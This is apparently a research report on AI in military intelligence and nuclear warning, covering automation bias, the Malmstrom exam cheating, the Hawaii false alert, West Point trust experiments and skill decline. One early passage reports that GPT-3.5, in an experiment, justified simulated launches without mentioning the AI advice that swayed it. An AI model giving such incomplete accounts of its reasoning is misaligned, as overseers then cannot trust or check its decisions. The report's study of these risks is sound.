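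The first part of her view is plainly right, as the Yinhe shows. The second is plausible, but a single incident cannot establish it. That would require comparing how often AI-assisted and unaided reports turn out to be wrong, and no such figures are public. The best reason to believe her is that a careless officer can be questioned about how they reached a conclusion, while a chatbot's answer to the same question may not be accurate. In Burga's experiment, GPT-3.5 justified most of its launches without mentioning the AI advice that had apparently changed its decision. AI also lets people "get to a bad idea faster", as one of CNN's sources said in a remark that Ornedo quotes. With it, one analyst can write more reports in a day, so carelessness can do more damage.

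Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. The term probably fits the analyst, who made an error of commission, but it implies over-trust, and the analyst's reasons are unknown. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much, may have known that it made mistakes but skipped the checks because superiors wanted reports quickly, or may never have learned how to check its answers. Keating notes that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used the tool.

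The term does not fit the commanders, who could not have trusted the machine too much if they did not know it had identified the cargo. They trusted an analyst and an institution, as readers of intelligence reports normally do. Captain Rogers's adviser on the Vincennes similarly believed what his colleagues told him about the airliner's altitude. The commanders and the analyst therefore need different remedies. Teaching commanders about the weaknesses of chatbots would not have helped them with a document that did not mention one. They needed to be told that a chatbot had been used, while the analyst needed training, time and a tool that showed its sources.

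### Before any missile warning

A president who hears that missiles may be on their way will already have a view of how likely an attack is, based in large part on intelligence reports from the preceding days and weeks. In the earlier worked example, the same alarm was right about 1 per cent of the time on an ordinary day and 91 per cent of the time in a crisis. If a false report makes an ordinary day look like a crisis, leaders will treat the alarm as 91 per cent likely to be right when the true figure is still 1 per cent. A perfect warning system would not correct this error, because it comes from what they believed before the alarm.

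False intelligence can also cause a crisis. If American troops had boarded the ship, Chinese leaders would have had to work out why they had made an armed attack on an innocent vessel, and might not have believed that a chatbot was to blame. They already have reasons to suspect American intentions. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that military researchers fear American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. If China had then dispersed its missiles to protect them, American analysts might have read this as preparation for an attack.

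China's military could make the same kind of error. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, found that researchers linked to the military see many uses for generative AI in intelligence work but also recognise its risks. It judged that the military probably favours models adapted for intelligence work over general-purpose ones. Such models might make fewer mistakes, but a Chinese commander reading a finished report would have the same difficulty seeing where it came from.

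The comparison with nuclear decisions has limits. It is unclear whether the false report ever reached the president. Ships are slow, and waiting a few more hours to board one would usually do little harm, so officials could take another look. A president facing a missile warning might have only minutes. However, officials should check intelligence before a missile warning, while they still have hours or days.

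### Rules since the incident

Schuler lists Pentagon principles that should have applied, which require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to use appropriate judgement. A conclusion that officials could trace only by digging into the report hardly meets the traceability requirement. But different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures, and CNN found no single standard for verifying the tools' output. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes an earlier trial in which Marines aboard three ships in the Pacific used generative AI to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to local threats.

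The Pentagon's statement to Europa Press, as the agency quotes it, mentions no new rule for such reports, though any change to internal procedures might well be secret. One public change concerns targeting rather than intelligence reports. Keating reports that after a strike on an Iranian school, the contractor Palantir upgraded its Maven system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

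In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a broader review of how the Pentagon oversees its AI. A Senate committee had requested the review in 2024, before the incident. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the Pentagon's chief AI officer define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum that handles problems with responsible AI, and that the office address its lack of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials also told the auditors that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely. More staff and regular meetings could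 help the department write a common standard, but the recommendations do not specify what an analyst should check or disclose.

*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial, announced on 7 October, that will use AI to manage how the Pentagon classifies information. Classification markings indicate how secret a document is but not how reliable it is, so even correct markings on the false report would have given commanders no reason to doubt it.

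## Missile-crew exams in 2014 and the Hawaii alert of 2018: operators who were poorly prepared

Better training could help prevent errors like the false report about the Chinese ship, but how much it helps depends on what people practise. In 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles had cheated on exams that most of them could have passed honestly. In 2018 a state agency in Hawaii that had rehearsed its missile alert 26 times sent a false alert to the whole state and took 38 minutes to correct it. Neither case involved AI. In both, people did well in tests or drills that left out much of what they might need.

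### Cheating for a perfect score

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana has 150 nuclear-armed missiles, which young officers control from underground capsules on 24-hour shifts. By January 2014, agents investigating drug offences had found answers to the missile crews' monthly exams on officers' phones. At a Defense Department (2014) briefing late that month, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that 92 officers had cheated or had known about it and kept quiet. By a second Defense Department (2014) briefing in March, the investigation had implicated 100 of the base's roughly 200 missile officers, and investigators had substantiated 79 of the 88 cases they had reviewed. The phones showed possible cheating as far back as November 2011.

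Each officer took three exams a month, of about 30 questions each. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* (2014) explains that the exams covered the handling of codes, missile operations and the response to a launch order. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used the scores as the main, and sometimes the only, basis for deciding whom to promote. James concluded that officers had cheated to get 100 per cent because they saw even 95 per cent as failure.

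That standard was unreasonable. An officer who knew 95 per cent of the material would pass a 30-question exam about 94 per cent of the time, but would answer all 90 of a month's questions correctly only about once in 100 months. Even an officer who knew 99 per cent would have a perfect month only about 40 per cent of the time.

Lieutenant General James Holmes, who led the investigation, called the "zero defect" culture "unrealistic and unobtainable". His superior, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, said that fear of failure had kept officers from identifying and working on their weaknesses. Wilson nevertheless blamed the cheating largely on four officers who had shared the answers. Holmes's evidence suggests a wider problem, since 60 per cent of the crew members he consulted at Malmstrom said their squadron leaders knew about the cheating. The Air Force found no cheating at its other missile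 bases, but there it relied mostly on asking people and did not search their phones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reports that the defense secretary learned of cheating in the Navy's nuclear program while the Air Force inquiries were still under way.

The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, and the base's missile commander resigned. The Air Force also made the monthly exams pass or fail, so commanders could no longer rank officers by their scores. Wilson announced a system borrowed from aircrews, with a short list of emergency steps to memorize and a full evaluation every 17 months. Officers would take written exams, handle an emergency in a simulator and work a real shift under observation as part of the evaluation. He wanted crews to make more decisions themselves, because some were phoning senior commanders for permission on matters a lieutenant or captain should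 decide.

### Tested on the familiar

The Air Force's defence was that nuclear crews are among the most heavily tested people in any force, and the test results support that defence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 missile officers sat the exam again after the scandal broke and 95.6 per cent passed, in line with earlier years. At Minot, another missile base, a joint team that included inspectors from outside the Air Force tested 320 crew members, and 99 per cent passed. The inspectors also watched 12 simulator runs and found no errors. The cheating had evidently not hidden widespread ignorance of the procedures. The tests also suit the job, because a launch officer must check an order and carry it out exactly.

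They are weaker evidence that crews could handle an unfamiliar fault. Twelve flawless runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 per cent, and the crews knew they were under national scrutiny. A year earlier, a commander at Minot had written of "rot in the crew force" after poor inspection results, including marginal simulator performances. Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014) describes a more realistic exercise at Malmstrom in 2013, in which security guards were too slow to retake a captured missile silo. The guards were not the officers who took the exams, but the exercise exposed a weakness that a written test would probably have missed.

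An exam can only cover problems that its writers anticipated. An officer may know every checklist and still not know what to do when two displays contradict each other and no checklist applies. She then has to work out what could cause the contradiction and which other source could settle it. The Army's drills for Patriot crews had the same gap. A culture that punishes every mistake makes the problem worse, because an officer who faces an unfamiliar situation needs to be able to say that she does not understand it.

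The evidence from Malmstrom applies only partly to missile warning. Launch crews mostly follow orders, while warning crews judge whether a signal is real. High exam scores among launch crews are therefore weak evidence of how well warning officers would judge a mistaken AI assessment.

### The drill in Hawaii

In 2017, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began to prepare for a possible North Korean missile attack. If US Pacific Command phoned with a warning, a small watch team would send an alert to mobile phones, televisions and radios.

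*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (James Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert networks. On 13 January 2018, the night supervisor ran a successful drill, then decided to hold another without notice at the 8 a.m. shift change, when it would be harder to respond. The day supervisor thought only the outgoing shift would take part, so he was not there to supervise his own team.

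At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the watch team, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle used the script for a real attack, including "this is not a drill". This broke the agency's procedure. The officer at the alert terminal opened a menu that listed live and test alerts together and chose the live one. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which it also displayed before tests. He clicked "yes", and the alert went out at 8:07.

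The officer later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the attack was real. Wiley's team could not interview him, so it could not rule out that he had chosen the wrong menu item by mistake. A clearer menu might have prevented such a mistake, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would have confirmed the alert however clear the prompt was. A second person would have helped in either case. Nicole McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because everyone else on duty knew it was a drill.

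The officer's account is plausible because he correctly remembered a phrase that should not have been in the recording. It also fits his record. The state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. His colleagues had been worried about him for more than ten years.

| Where the fault lay | What went wrong | What would have helped |
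|---|---|---|
| Officer at the terminal | Missed the word "exercise" and sent a live alert | Checking with a colleague |
| Supervisors | Used the wrong script and left the day shift unsupervised | A written plan for the drill |
| Software | Showed live and test alerts in one menu, with the same prompt for both | A separate system for tests |
| Procedure | Let one person send an alert, and had no plan for a false one | A second approval and a prepared correction |
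| Management | Kept an officer with a long record of poor work in a critical post | Acting on earlier complaints |

The agency fired the officer. That dealt with one cause, but another tired or distracted person could have made the same mistake with the same recording and software.

### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The team learned of the error within about a minute, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert. By 8:12 it had cancelled the alert, which stopped the networks from repeating it but did not notify the public of the error. For the next 15 minutes, staff phoned county officials and broadcasters and posted on social media. Governor David Ige did not share the correction on Twitter until 8:24 because he did not know his password. At 8:27, staff met to discuss how to send a correction over the alert networks. They took four minutes to settle on a message type and 14 more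 to write and send the correction.

Oliveira found that the agency wrongly thought it had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) first. Once staff got through, FEMA agreed within 45 seconds. The lack of a prepared correction caused far more delay. Oliveira reports that the agency's planners had already seen the need for an "all clear" message, and that finishing it in the previous two months would have prevented the delay.

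The drills had hidden this gap. The agency's checklist had 20 steps, but the drill on 13 January stopped after the seventh, long before the steps for standing down. The 26 successful rehearsals had therefore taught the team to send an alert quickly, but not to withdraw one. The team had also been using new software for only about a month, and many thought their training on it was inadequate. A second state review, Brigadier General Kenneth Hara's *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (2018), found that drills had begun before the agency had a complete plan for a missile attack.

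The Hawaii alert carried little risk of nuclear war because it went to the public, and Pacific Command already knew that nobody had launched a missile. A false report from a nuclear warning centre would go to people who could order a launch, and any correction would have to reach them before they decided. A correction that took 38 minutes would arrive too late for that decision, even if the reported missile were intercontinental.

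### What competence with an AI aid would require

An operator might learn in a day how to open an alert in an AI warning aid, read the assessment and pass it on. Using the aid well would require at least four more skills.

An officer would first need to know where the aid fails. Instructors could show her recorded cases and, before revealing the aid's answer, ask her to predict whether it will be right. This tests her understanding of the aid better than asking only whether a missile is present.

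She would also need to know what its percentages mean. Suppose engineers developed the software on equal numbers of missiles and harmless heat sources. If it gives a 94 per cent chance of a missile, a missile is about 16 times as likely as a harmless source to produce that signal. But if only one in 1,000 of the heat sources that the satellites pick up is a missile, the true chance is about 1.5 per cent. An officer who did not know which base rate the software assumed could overestimate the chance of a missile by a factor of about 60.

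A third ability is checking raw data, which takes both access and practice. Someone who has only seen infrared images with the software's label beside them may not be able to read one without it. Finally, the crew would need to keep working without the aid if it failed or if they stopped trusting it. That includes tracing and withdrawing any report the aid had already sent, which the team in Hawaii had never practised.

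Testing these abilities would take many examples. An officer who catches 90 per cent of the aid's errors has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. An examiner who wants good evidence that an officer catches more than 90 per cent must therefore show her about 29 errors, roughly the number of questions in one of Malmstrom's exams, and she must catch them all. The errors should be of different kinds and mixed with surprising alerts that are correct.

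### Who is learning about AI

Little public information exists on what warning crews learn about AI. In September 2026, Air Education and Training Command's *First Command Unveils Tech Blueprint* (2026) announced guidance on information technology, data and AI for the command, which trains Air Force personnel. The guidance is a general strategy rather than a course on judging missile warnings.

The courses and materials that outsiders can see are mostly for policy specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Mishra and Reiner's technical primer in 2025 and has since started an accelerator programme that gives mid-career national security professionals practical experience with AI. One member of the first group, profiled in the institute's *Dr. Chantell Murphy*, manages research on nuclear safeguards and verification at the Y-12 weapons complex. These specialists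 may write the rules for AI in nuclear command, but they will not be the operators handling an alert.

These programmes try to close the gap between AI developers, who seldom know how a warning centre works, and nuclear specialists, who seldom know how a model fails. Catherine Murphy spent a week with the first group in the San Francisco Bay Area and wrote in *Two Black Boxes* that the two urgently need shared knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought both kinds of expert together with officials and funders, and had to give participants background papers beforehand. Such meetings can help people ask better questions, but they are too short to teach a nuclear planner to judge a model's test results.

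Senior leaders have less time to learn, and they change often. Richard Correll took over US Strategic Command in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) from General Cotton, who had promised that the command would use AI. Even the present system is hard to master in one posting. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes an earlier commander, General John Hyten, who said after 27 months in the job that he could not "effectively explain" why nuclear command and control was so reliable. He said this was because its builders had put it together 50 years earlier, through different pathways and structures.

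Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies how governments can prepare people to use AI in decisions about military force, therefore recommends not only educating individuals but also assigning people to challenge assumptions and keeping audit trails of how an organisation reached its conclusions. A new commander could use such a trail to see when earlier crews had overruled the AI and whether they had been right.

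## West Point cadets and the general public: does training improve trust in AI advice?

Military academies teach future officers about AI partly to help them judge its advice better. In an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. However, the cadets were also much better at the task itself, which could explain most or all of the difference.

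### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The experiment used a task that two of its three researchers had earlier given to the general public. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In the five easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the answer. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

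After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The message said this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers wrote all the advice and made it wrong at random about half the time, whichever adviser it supposedly came from.

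### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to know when to check it. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

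Each person received a background score from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz about AI, how much they had heard about it, and their experience of programming and using AI products. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with no background, rose to 25 per cent as the score increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent.

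The rise is better supported than the fall. The equation behind the curve gives 16 per cent only for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. The highest score was about 0.9, where the equation gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people who knew nothing. Very few people scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

Half of the AI advice was right, so changing an answer to follow it was not necessarily over-reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at changes that followed AI advice and either corrected a mistake or introduced one. About half of these changes were corrections among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. The more knowledgeable people therefore seem to have been better at choosing when to take the advice.

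People changed their answers most often when a well-tested human analyst advised them, but when the adviser was still in testing, they listened more to an AI than to a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished AI to an analyst who is still learning. People with below-average trust in AI took little notice of how much testing it was said to have had.

If the curve describes what happens as a person learns, a short briefing on AI could make an official slightly more likely to over-rely on it. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways too, such as how carefully they look at pictures.

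### What the cadets did

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and its theme for that academic year was "The Human and the Machine".

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
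| Changed their answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switching rate discussed in the study's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| The same rate, adviser "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| The same rate, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
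| "Algorithm aversion", share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The study gives two sets of switching rates. The higher rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, come from its descriptive tables and count every round in which someone received advice and gave a different final answer. The lower rates, which Kahn and colleagues use to compare types of adviser, are about half as large. They do not define these rates, but counting only changes made after wrong advice would produce figures of about that size. On either measure, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as civilians.

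The cadets' response to the adviser's testing is the best evidence that their trust was calibrated. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The comparable civilians hardly reacted to these descriptions. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the cadets' skill at the task cannot explain why they trusted one adviser more than the other.

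However, the label the cadets responded to was uninformative in this experiment, since the "extensively" tested adviser was wrong just as often. In real life the same label could be useful or misleading, so officers need to know what the tests found. The US Army had tested Patriot repeatedly before 2003, and the results were a reason to trust it less, but a crew told only that it had been tested repeatedly would have trusted it more.

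Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. Their figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all such rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. A better measure is how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. Adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and background and trust in AI, this rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, is entirely below the civilians'.

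The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative, because the study seems to have counted people as averse when the AI agreed with them and they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues conclude from these figures that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, and far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the AI was right in only about half of these rounds, so a rate of 45 per cent of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. That is impossible if rejecting advice means disagreeing with it, because at least half of their first answers were probably already correct.

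A rough correction suggests that the cadets may have been less averse to AI advice than the civilians. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, 77 of every 100 pieces of correct advice would only have confirmed a cadet's answer, and the cadets would have ignored 12 of the other 23. For civilians, 52 would have been confirmations, and they would have ignored 38 of the other 48. First answers were probably less accurate under time pressure, so the real difference may be smaller.

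### Better judgement or better eyesight?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the results as evidence that training works. Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove this, although they also conclude that training can reduce such biases. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

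The cadets' skill at recognising aircraft is an obvious alternative explanation. The civilians were right 52 per cent of the time in practice, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Suppose that a typical civilian and a typical cadet both believe the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When the AI disagrees with the civilian, it has a 68 per cent chance of being right, so the civilian should switch. When it disagrees with the cadet, who is right 77 per cent of the time unaided, that chance is only 41 per cent, so the cadet should not. The cadet will therefore follow the AI less, even though both trust it equally and act sensibly.

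Skill also helps people judge how reliable an adviser is. A cadet who could recognise the aircraft would soon notice that the AI was often wrong, while a civilian who was guessing would not. This could explain why cadets had a lower opinion of AI than civilians did when questioned after the test. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points. Among civilians, more agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

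Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. But five questions with two possible answers each are a poor measure of skill, since someone who guesses has an even chance of getting three or more right. The civilians' scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and pure guessing would produce 22. Most of the variation in their scores was therefore due to luck, so adjusting for the scores removes only a small part of the effect of real skill.

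Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey allows a rough estimate of that effect. People with no correct answers in practice changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score. On those figures, the cadets' lead of 25 percentage points in practice would reduce switching by only about 2 points. But luck accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in practice scores, so the figures greatly understate the effect of skill. Correcting for this makes the expected reduction about five times as large, or about 9 points. The cadets' greater skill at the task could therefore explain the whole gap in switching between civilians (23 per cent) and cadets (14 per cent), assuming that skill affects both groups in the same way.

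The two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the aircraft task does not depend on technology and most people's knowledge of AI has changed little. But they also write that some of the cadets' higher AI scores undoubtedly reflect the spread of AI tools since then. The civilians came from nine countries, and only 36 per cent had studied science or engineering, compared with 59 per cent of the cadets. The course director invited 529 cadets, and the 45 per cent who volunteered earned a tiny amount of course credit. They may have tried harder than the civilians. Civilians who clicked through the survey carelessly would score about 50 per cent during practice and change many answers for no reason.

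In the adjusted comparison, AI background made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. People with more background should have followed it less often if learning about AI was what protected the cadets. Horowitz and Kahn's curve doesn't predict the cadets' result either. Its equation puts the peak of reliance on AI at a background score of 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41. They may be past the peak, because the two studies calculate the score slightly differently and the unadjusted averages peak lower. Still, the curve is weak support for the claim that the cadets' education made them less reliant on AI.

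A better experiment would randomly assign some cadets to take a course on AI this term and the rest to take it next term, and test both groups between the terms. The groups would then be roughly similar in eyesight, effort and year. The researchers could also vary the course, for example by letting one group practise with an AI that sometimes fails, as Burga recommends for nuclear operators.

### Soldiers who ignore the machine

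Two other military experiments found little sign of over-trust. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of its researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information about the target.

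Shereshevsky concludes that there was no evidence of automation bias, but warns against relying too much on a single study. The participants preferred human advice, but approving fewer strikes on an AI's advice is a mistake only if the AI is at least as reliable as the officers.

People may also behave differently in real operations. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) contrasts the result with reports that Israeli operators approved targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hasty approvals were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, testing individual operators for automation bias would miss the problem, since operators could be following a policy that set the required level of confidence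 too low.

In the second experiment, conducted in Australia in 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films through the sight of a remote-controlled gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In each film, a stranger approached friendly troops, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of AI recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on how often the trainees made the right decision. With so few participants, however, even the most precise estimate does not rule out that correct labels raised the odds of a right decision by half.

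Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have ignored the labels because they knew the labels could be wrong and could see for themselves whether the stranger was holding a gun or a camera. The students in Skitka's flight simulations could also see the correct readings, but often followed wrong instructions. Those students had several tasks at once, whereas the Australian trainees had only one person to watch. A busy warning officer would be more like Skitka's students.

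### What the task leaves out

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior personnel do this work. The results are therefore most relevant to people who classify objects quickly, such as a Patriot crew or a warning officer looking at a new track.

Even for them, the experiment was easier than the real job because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and a reminder of that answer stayed in front of them. A warning officer would usually see the software's assessment first and might never form an independent view. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas one in a warning centre might be right for years, so its users might become less watchful. Because participants always had to answer, the task could not measure errors of omission.

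Participants in the experiment always saw both possible answers on the screen, but an AI system that sorts intelligence or proposes plans may also determine which options a commander sees. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that such systems can narrow the choices before a commander knows that any choice has been made. Skill at rejecting bad recommendations does not help a commander find a better option that the system left out.

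Generals also have a career reason to follow AI advice. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that commanders who trust their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent, while those who follow an AI can argue that they used the most advanced tool available. The cadets had no such reason, because nobody would hold them responsible for a wrong answer.

Evidence about senior officers mostly concerns what they say they would trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the view that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. However, an officer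 who sets sensible conditions in a survey might still follow a wrong recommendation in a crisis.

A president's situation differs even more from the cadets'. He would have minutes rather than seconds to decide, and he could question advisers. But he would probably have no practice at judging missile warnings, and his briefing might not include the raw data. In that respect he resembles the civilians, who could barely do better than guess and had good reason to take advice from a source they thought reliable. No course on AI would enable him to check a warning himself, so he would depend on officers who can still read the sensor data without the software.

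## Endoscopists, pilots and programmers: how skills decline when machines do the work

Early-warning officers who can read sensor data unaided may lose that ability once software does it for them, and officers who join later may never gain it. Doctors, pilots and programmers have already had parts of their work automated. In Poland, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unaided examinations after their clinics introduced AI, although a larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Airline pilots accustomed to automation could still fly by hand, but many lost track of their route or followed a faulty instrument. Programmers who learned a new tool with AI's help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI.

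### The work that automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the basic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. The plant is probably behaving strangely by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice because the machine has handled the ordinary cases. Hawley later made a similar argument about Patriot crews.

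Bainbridge thought that automation weakens operators' knowledge as well as their manual skill. People recall quickly only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She noted a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

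An operator who takes over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge wrote that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, studied this kind of knowledge, called situation awareness. It means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave volunteers a navigation task with help from an expert system. Those who had left the decisions to the system had understood the situation less well, and they took longer to decide when it failed.

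Even a highly skilled officer can lose situation awareness during one quiet shift. If regaining it took her 15 to 30 minutes, an intercontinental missile could land in that time.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A warning officer would face the same problem with software that merged data from hundreds of sensors. To judge its answer, she would need her own sense of what a real launch looks like.

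### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

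Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

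The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Examinations with AI in the same months found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so a decline in the doctors' unaided skill alone would not easily explain this result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI appeared to help in those trials partly because using it had made the doctors worse at working without it.

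The result also depends heavily on five doctors, all women, whose detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4. The five account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections, compared with what both groups would have found at their earlier rates. Part of their fall could be chance, since a group that starts unusually high tends to move back towards the average. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

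### Did the loss last?

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

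| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, AI still in use on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, AI removed |
| Pedersen and colleagues: less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, AI removed |

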